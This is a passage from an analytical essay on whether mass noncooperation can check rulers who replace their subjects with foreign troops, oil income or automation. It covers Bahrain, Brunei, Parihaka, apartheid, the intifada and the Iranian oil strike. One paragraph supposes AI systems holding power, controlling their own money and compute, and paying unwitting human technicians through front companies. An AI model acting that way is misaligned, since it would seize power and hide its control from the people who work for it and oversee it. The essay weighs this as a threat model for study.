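A mass movement could still matter by influencing the engineers, much as the crowd in Belgrade influenced police commanders, rather than by putting direct pressure on the ruler. The engineers' parents and neighbours could refuse to have anything to do with them, a method Sharp lists as the social boycott. A large movement could also offer them protection afterwards, as the Salvadoran strikers did for Martínez. This approach can fail in a way that a general strike can't, because the engineers may be foreigners, live in guarded compounds,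 or agree with the ruler.

### How the answer differs for each controller

An established ruler who is automating his government is the most vulnerable to mass refusal, at least for now. He still needs police to enforce his orders in person, workers to run the power grid and taxpayers to supply most of his revenue. The public can affect how soon he can do without them, for instance by supporting engineers who refuse to build his systems or technicians who refuse to install them. Rulers with oil income and rented foreign AI, such as those in the Gulf, need their own citizens less to begin with. Pressure on their AI suppliers and the suppliers' governments may then achieve more than a strike at home.

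A small group that seized power from inside an AI company would start with excellent engineers and almost nothing else. It would need electricity from a utility it didn't own and chips from manufacturers it didn't control, and the police could arrest its members. If a few hundred of the company's employees refused to help, they might stop the group before it seized power. Afterwards, the group would need soldiers, officials and utility workers to obey it, and a broad refusal in the first days could defeat it, as long as it had no machines that could do their jobs. Once it had taken over a government's army and grid, it would be in much the same position as an established ruler.

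If AI systems held power themselves and could maintain their own software, they would not need human programmers, so the digital praetorians would lose their leverage. The electricians and technicians would keep theirs until robots could replace them, but the AI systems might pay them to do the work. Veitch describes AI agents, built on the technology behind cryptocurrencies, that can manage their own money and computing resources, and he argues that even the strictest authoritarian state could lose control of autonomous AI. A technician who received his instructions and wages through an ordinary-looking company might not know that he was working for an AI system, in which case he could not deliberately withdraw his cooperation from it.

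## What happened where rulers did not need the people they ruled

Many rulers have found soldiers, workers or money outside the population they ruled, so they lost less than Martínez did in 1944 when their subjects stopped cooperating. No ruler has yet governed with machines alone, so these cases are the closest historical evidence on the dispute over automated rule.

### Galtung's chain of intermediaries

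In a 1989 essay for a volume on Israel and Palestine, the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, a founder of peace research, shared Lipsitz and Kritzer's doubt that noncooperation can work against an oppressor who doesn't depend on the oppressed. He was also concerned with social distance, because soldiers who see their victims as less than human can keep obeying cruel orders however bravely the victims behave.

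Galtung's answer was a "great chain of nonviolence". The oppressed appeal to people somewhat closer to the oppressor, who appeal to others closer still, until the pressure reaches someone the oppressor needs. Andrew Rigby applies the idea to Israel in *Links in the Chain*, a chapter of his book on the first Palestinian intifada. Galtung expected protests by sympathetic Israelis to affect soldiers' morale and Israeli opinion more than Palestinian protests could. One Israeli who demonstrated in the West Bank in the 1980s recalled, "The army would not kill us because we are Jews."

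In *Nonviolence and the case of the extremely ruthless opponent* (1994), the peace researcher Ralph Summy shifted the emphasis from distance to need. He asked whether a ruler's ruthlessness is what makes nonviolence fail, as critics claim. He thought a ruler could be as brutal to people he had no use for as to people he considered subhuman. The distinction matters in practice because a sympathetic journalist can make victims seem more human, but a reservist who refuses to serve also deprives the army of a soldier.

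Summy's examples vary in strength. He thought Black Americans in the South had little economic power over segregationists, so they appealed to Northerners, who pressed the federal government to impose civil rights laws on the South. That describes how the laws came about, but it understates the leverage Black Southerners had locally, since they made up most of the bus passengers in Montgomery, Alabama, when they began their boycott in 1955. He also argued that Americans who opposed the Vietnam War applied pressure that the Vietnamese could not. But North Vietnam and its allies in the South were fighting a war that killed about 58,000 Americans, so the case is weak evidence of what unarmed people can achieve through intermediaries.

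Israel shows more clearly how a chain works and where it weakens, because many Israelis were willing to protest but few withheld anything the army needed. In September 1982, after a militia allied with Israel had massacred people in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps, a reported 400,000 Israelis, about a tenth of the population, demonstrated in Tel Aviv. The government set up an inquiry, and its findings led to Ariel Sharon's removal as defence minister. But Peace Now, the movement behind the demonstration, rejected civil disobedience and refused to support soldiers who would not serve. A smaller group, Yesh Gvul, collected about 2,500 reservists' signatures against serving in Lebanon, and the authorities tried about 160 for refusing.

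Every extra link gives the pressure another chance to fail. Suppose that four groups must each persuade the next, and that each has a 70 percent chance of doing so. The whole chain then works with probability

0.7^4 = 24 percent.

If a movement had three independent chains, perhaps through reservists, foreign governments and business, and each had a 24 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would rise to 1 − (1 − 0.24)^3 = 56 percent. These numbers are invented, and real chains are rarely independent, but a movement with little direct leverage has good reason to build several.

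### Bahrain's foreign soldiers

Bahrain's ruling family, the Al Khalifa, is Sunni, while most citizens are Shia. When protesters occupied a central roundabout in February 2011, they faced security forces that the family had recruited partly from abroad. Black (2011) listed Jordan, Pakistan and Yemen among the recruits' home countries. *The Baloch Network behind Bahrain’s Regime Stability* (Lutfi 2018) cites estimates that about 40 percent of the army's rank and file were Baloch, an ethnic group whose homeland spans parts of Iran, Pakistan and Afghanistan. "Our own Shia cannot join the security forces," the human-rights activist Nabeel Rajab told Al Jazeera (*Pakistani troops aid Bahrain’s crackdown*, 2011).

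The Carnegie Endowment points out that foreign recruits are less likely to defect, as long as the ruler pays them well. In Bahrain they could also expect to lose their jobs, and perhaps their right to stay, if the monarchy fell.

In March 2011, Saudi-led troops crossed the causeway into Bahrain. Jadaliyya says they helped crush the uprising, but The National Interest's *The New Bahrain-Pakistan Alliance* describes them as a reserve, while Bahrain's own National Guard broke up demonstrations and arrested leaders. The troops may have mattered most by showing that the ruling family would survive. An officer in Bahrain thinking of refusing orders could see that another army was ready to replace him.

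The monarchy could also manage without many of its citizens' labour. Unions called a general strike that month, but foreigners held about three-quarters of the jobs in Bahrain. Employers dismissed more than 4,000 people over the unrest, according to the commission of inquiry that the king later appointed. The monarchy did not depend much on its citizens for money either. According to Lutfi, Bahrain had lacked oil wealth of its own for decades and relied mainly on income from refining cheap Saudi oil.

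All this helps explain how the movement could fail despite its extraordinary turnout, but it's hard to say how much the foreign soldiers contributed. Sunni tribes loyal to the family supplied the senior officers, who might have kept a Bahraini force in line too. The king did not need most of his people, but he also had the support of a substantial minority, and tens of thousands of mostly Sunni citizens rallied for the monarchy in February.

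He also depended heavily on his recruits. Lutfi reports that newly hired Pakistani soldiers protested for better wages soon after the uprising, and that the army sent over 400 of them home. Senior officers then asked long-serving foreign soldiers to find trustworthy replacements through their relatives. The most useful recruiters were often low-ranking Baloch who worked as chauffeurs, cooks or gardeners at officers' homes. No single government could cut off this supply. When war in Pakistani Balochistan restricted recruitment in the 1970s, Bahrain hired Baloch from elsewhere.

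A chain of the kind Galtung described would have had to run through Pakistan, Saudi Arabia or the United States, whose Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain. The Pakistani link was weak partly because, as the Lowy Institute explains, two military welfare organisations had hired the recruits. Pakistan's prime minister denied supplying troops. Dawn reported attacks on Pakistanis in Bahrain that killed at least one policeman, and these are unlikely to have made the recruits more sympathetic. The American link was stronger. Lutfi cites leaked documents suggesting that officials in Washington seriously considered abandoning the regime, and thinks the ruling family enlarged its forces partly so that a future uprising would not lead those officials to consider it again.

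### Brunei's foreign rescue

The 1962 revolt in Brunei shows that a ruler can survive with foreign troops after losing his people's political support. It doesn't show how noncooperation would have fared, because the rebels were armed. The party behind the revolt had won every available seat on the Legislative Council a few months earlier, according to The Gurkha Museum's *6th Gurkha Rifles*. The party's fighters seized the Seria oilfield in December, according to the colonial secretary's statement to the House of Commons, quoted in Declassified UK's *Brunei*.

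The Sultan asked for help under his treaty with Britain. Within hours, two companies of Gurkhas, Nepali soldiers in the British Army, left Singapore for Brunei, according to the National Army Museum. Kershaw, in *The Last Brunei Revolt?*, judges that the revolt came close to undermining the monarchy, so the Gurkhas' speed probably mattered. They are still there at the Sultan's invitation, according to The Gurkha Museum's *Guardians of the Sultanate*. Progressive International's *Brunei* (2025) reports that he pays for them from his oil wealth.

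The Sultan had come to depend on the British government instead of his subjects, and that government answered to British voters. An unarmed movement that held every elected seat might have embarrassed ministers who were giving up colonies elsewhere. By taking police stations and hostages, the rebels made it easy for those ministers to justify sending troops. But oil gave Britain a reason to protect the Sultan whatever the rebels did. Phenomenal World's *Oil in the Imperial Periphery* (2025) traces the existence of Brunei, Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar as separate states to the colonial politics of oil. Small populations, oil and foreign protectors therefore tend to occur together in these states, and we can't tell from two cases which of these factors kept a ruler in power.

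### Rulers who wanted workers and rulers who wanted land

Apartheid's planners wanted Black South Africans to live apart from white people but still work in their mines, factories and homes. White people made up about 15 percent of the population in the 1980s, so they could not do all this work themselves. Mass strikes around Durban in 1973 showed how vulnerable employers were to stoppages, and in 1979 the government began to recognise Black trade unions.

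Mining companies had tried to protect themselves by hiring abroad, much as Bahrain did with soldiers. In the early 1970s, about four-fifths of the Black workers in the gold mines were foreign. In 1974, after a plane crash killed over 70 Malawian miners, Malawi's president withdrew more than 100,000 miners. The companies hired South Africans instead, who formed their own mineworkers' union in 1982.

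Even workers whom the economy needed could lose a strike. In 1987 about 300,000 South African miners stopped work for three weeks, and the companies dismissed some 50,000 of them and conceded little on pay. Pressure also came from American banks, whose customers and shareholders objected to apartheid, and which stopped renewing loans to South Africa in 1985. The white business owners who later turned against apartheid were therefore losing both labour and credit, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two.

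Settlers who wanted land had much less to lose from noncooperation. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that such settlers set out to replace the inhabitants, whereas other colonisers mainly exploited the inhabitants' labour. The village of Parihaka in New Zealand is an example. From 1879, Māori followers of the prophets Te Whiti o Rongomai and Tohu Kākahi ploughed up land that the government had confiscated for settlers. They did not resist arrest, and the government held hundreds without trial. In November 1881 about 1,600 police and volunteers marched on the village, where children met them with songs and bread. The police and volunteers arrested the leaders, drove most of the people out and tore down houses.

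The villagers kept almost perfect discipline and still lost. The government needed neither their work nor their taxes, and it found enough settlers willing to march on the village. But Parihaka differed from apartheid South Africa in more than economic leverage. By 1881 settlers outnumbered Māori by about ten to one, and no foreign bank was going to withdraw a loan over what happened there.

The Cherokee had more help from intermediaries when the state of Georgia wanted their land. Missionaries and Northern sympathisers petitioned the US Congress against removal, and the House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830 by only 102 votes to 97. The bill would have failed if three of its supporters had voted against it. The Cherokee won a case in the Supreme Court in 1832, but troops expelled them in 1838 and thousands died.

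The first intifada falls between these examples, because Israel used Palestinian labour but could increasingly do without it. In 1987, over 100,000 Palestinians from the occupied territories worked in Israel. They made up about 7 percent of Israel's workforce but more than a third of the Palestinian workforce, so a strike hurt Palestinians far more than it hurt Israel. In 1990 alone, about 185,000 immigrants arrived from the Soviet Union, many of them looking for work. Rigby thought Israel wanted the land without its people and could therefore tolerate a good deal of noncooperation.

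The uprising still changed Israel's position by making the occupation harder to sustain, although Palestinians could not end it. Véronique Dudouet's *Nonviolent resistance and conflict transformation in power asymmetries* (2008) uses the uprising as an example of how unarmed resistance can make a relationship less unequal before negotiations. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization recognised each other in 1993.

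### Oil wealth and regime survival

A ruler with oil income needs less of his people's money and can spend that income on soldiers and loyalty. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed this idea of the "rentier state" in 1970, using Iran as his case. The "intelligence curse" is modeled on it.

Oil-rich rulers seem to last longer. Benjamin Smith's *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World* (2004) studied 107 developing countries between 1960 and 1999 and found that oil wealth went with more durable governments and fewer anti-government protests. When oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, the countries most dependent on oil saw more protest, but their governments were not significantly more likely to fall. This suggests that they had used the money to build something that outlasted the boom, such as parties or patronage networks. Michael Ross's *The Oil Curse* (2012) reported that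 oil states were 50 percent more likely than others to have autocratic rulers.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, because a government may have been autocratic before anyone found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more autocratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after governments took over their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s. Before that, foreign companies kept much of the profit. The reply is persuasive because oil should free a ruler from relying on taxpayers only once he receives the money.

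Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015) that dictatorships became less likely to lose power to a rival autocratic group when their oil income rose. They found no similar protection against democratisation. Oil income also raised military spending, which may have kept officers from attempting coups. If they are right, oil has helped dictators buy off generals more than it has protected them from the public.

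### The Iranian oil strike of 1978–79

Iran had inspired the theory of the rentier state, and in 1978 its oil workers exposed a flaw in that theory. Oil supplied about three-quarters of the Shah's revenue. On 9 September, the day after troops killed protesters in Tehran's Jaleh Square, workers at the Tehran refinery went on strike. By early November about 37,000 workers had joined, and output had fallen from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million.

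Iran normally exported about 5 million barrels of oil a day at roughly $13 each. That came to $65 million a day, or about $1,750 for each of the 37,000 strikers. Few taxpayers could have cost the Shah that much by refusing to pay. Oil had made him less dependent on the public as a whole but far more dependent on the few people who produced it.

A new military government ordered the strikers back to work in November, and output recovered for several weeks, but they walked out again in December. By the end of the month, exports had stopped and Iran was short of fuel for its own use. Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled leader of the revolution, then sent a committee to the oilfields to ask for enough production to supply Iranian households. The strikers agreed, though they would not obey the government, which suggests that the Shah had lost his authority over them as well as his export income. He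 left the country on 16 January.

The oil workers' strike did not bring him down by itself. He had large foreign reserves, and civil servants, bank staff and customs officers were also on strike. The oil workers joined after months of mass protest, when refusing to work had already become less risky.

In Venezuela, an oil strike without that wider support failed. In December 2002, managers and workers at the state oil company stopped work to force President Hugo Chávez from office, and output fell to a small fraction of its usual 3 million barrels a day. Chávez still had the army and millions of supporters. He dismissed about 18,000 employees, nearly half the company's staff, and restarted production with soldiers, retired workers and those who had stayed. The strike collapsed after two months. Oil workers can cut off a ruler's income at once, but they cannot defeat him if he can replace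 them before they force him out.

### From foreign soldiers to machines

Each of these rulers escaped one kind of dependence by relying on somebody else.

| Ruler or government | What replaced the public | Who could still have refused | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, 2011 | Foreign recruits and workers, Saudi-led troops | Recruits and allied governments | Backed the ruler |
| Brunei, 1962 | British troops | The British government | Sent the troops |
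| New Zealand, 1881 | Settlers | Police and volunteers | Marched on the village |
| Israel, 1987–93 | Immigrant workers | Voters and reservists | Many protested; few refused to serve |
| Iran, 1978 | Oil income | Oil workers | Cut off the income |

In the first three rows, the people who could have refused stood to gain from the ruler's survival or felt no tie to his opponents. This gives some support to writers who expect automation to weaken mass noncooperation. The Al Khalifa family could withstand most Bahrainis' refusal without machines, and men with rifles took Parihaka. A ruler could gain the same protection by using machines to replace only the people who might side with the public, and buying the rest of what he needed from people who would not.

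Iran's case supports Gunitsky and Schneier instead. They expect a future ruler to be vulnerable to his engineers, and the Shah was just as vulnerable to his oil workers. Venezuela's case suggests that such a ruler could recover by replacing his engineers, and machines could make that much easier. Chávez needed weeks to find enough people who understood refineries, and Bahrain needed recruiters with relatives across the Indian Ocean. A government with working software could copy it in minutes, though it would still need enough chips and robots.

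The largest difference from machines is that every substitute in these cases was a person. Pakistani soldiers wanted better pay, and Malawi's president could call his miners home. British voters might have objected to the troops their government sent. Even where such people stayed loyal, an opposition could try to reach them, their families or their governments. A machine has no home country that can recall it, so Galtung's chain would have to run through the ruler's suppliers and engineers, for as long as he needed them.

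Rulers have sometimes treated people they didn't need better than Parihaka suggests. Abu Dhabi, Kuwait and Qatar have shared their oil wealth with a large part of their citizens, as Lutfi notes, which counts against any simple prediction that rulers with independent incomes will neglect their people. But the citizens are few, and the rulers still want the loyalty of the citizens' tribes. They have no such reason to share wealth with the migrant workers who make up most of the population in these states, and those workers have received far less.
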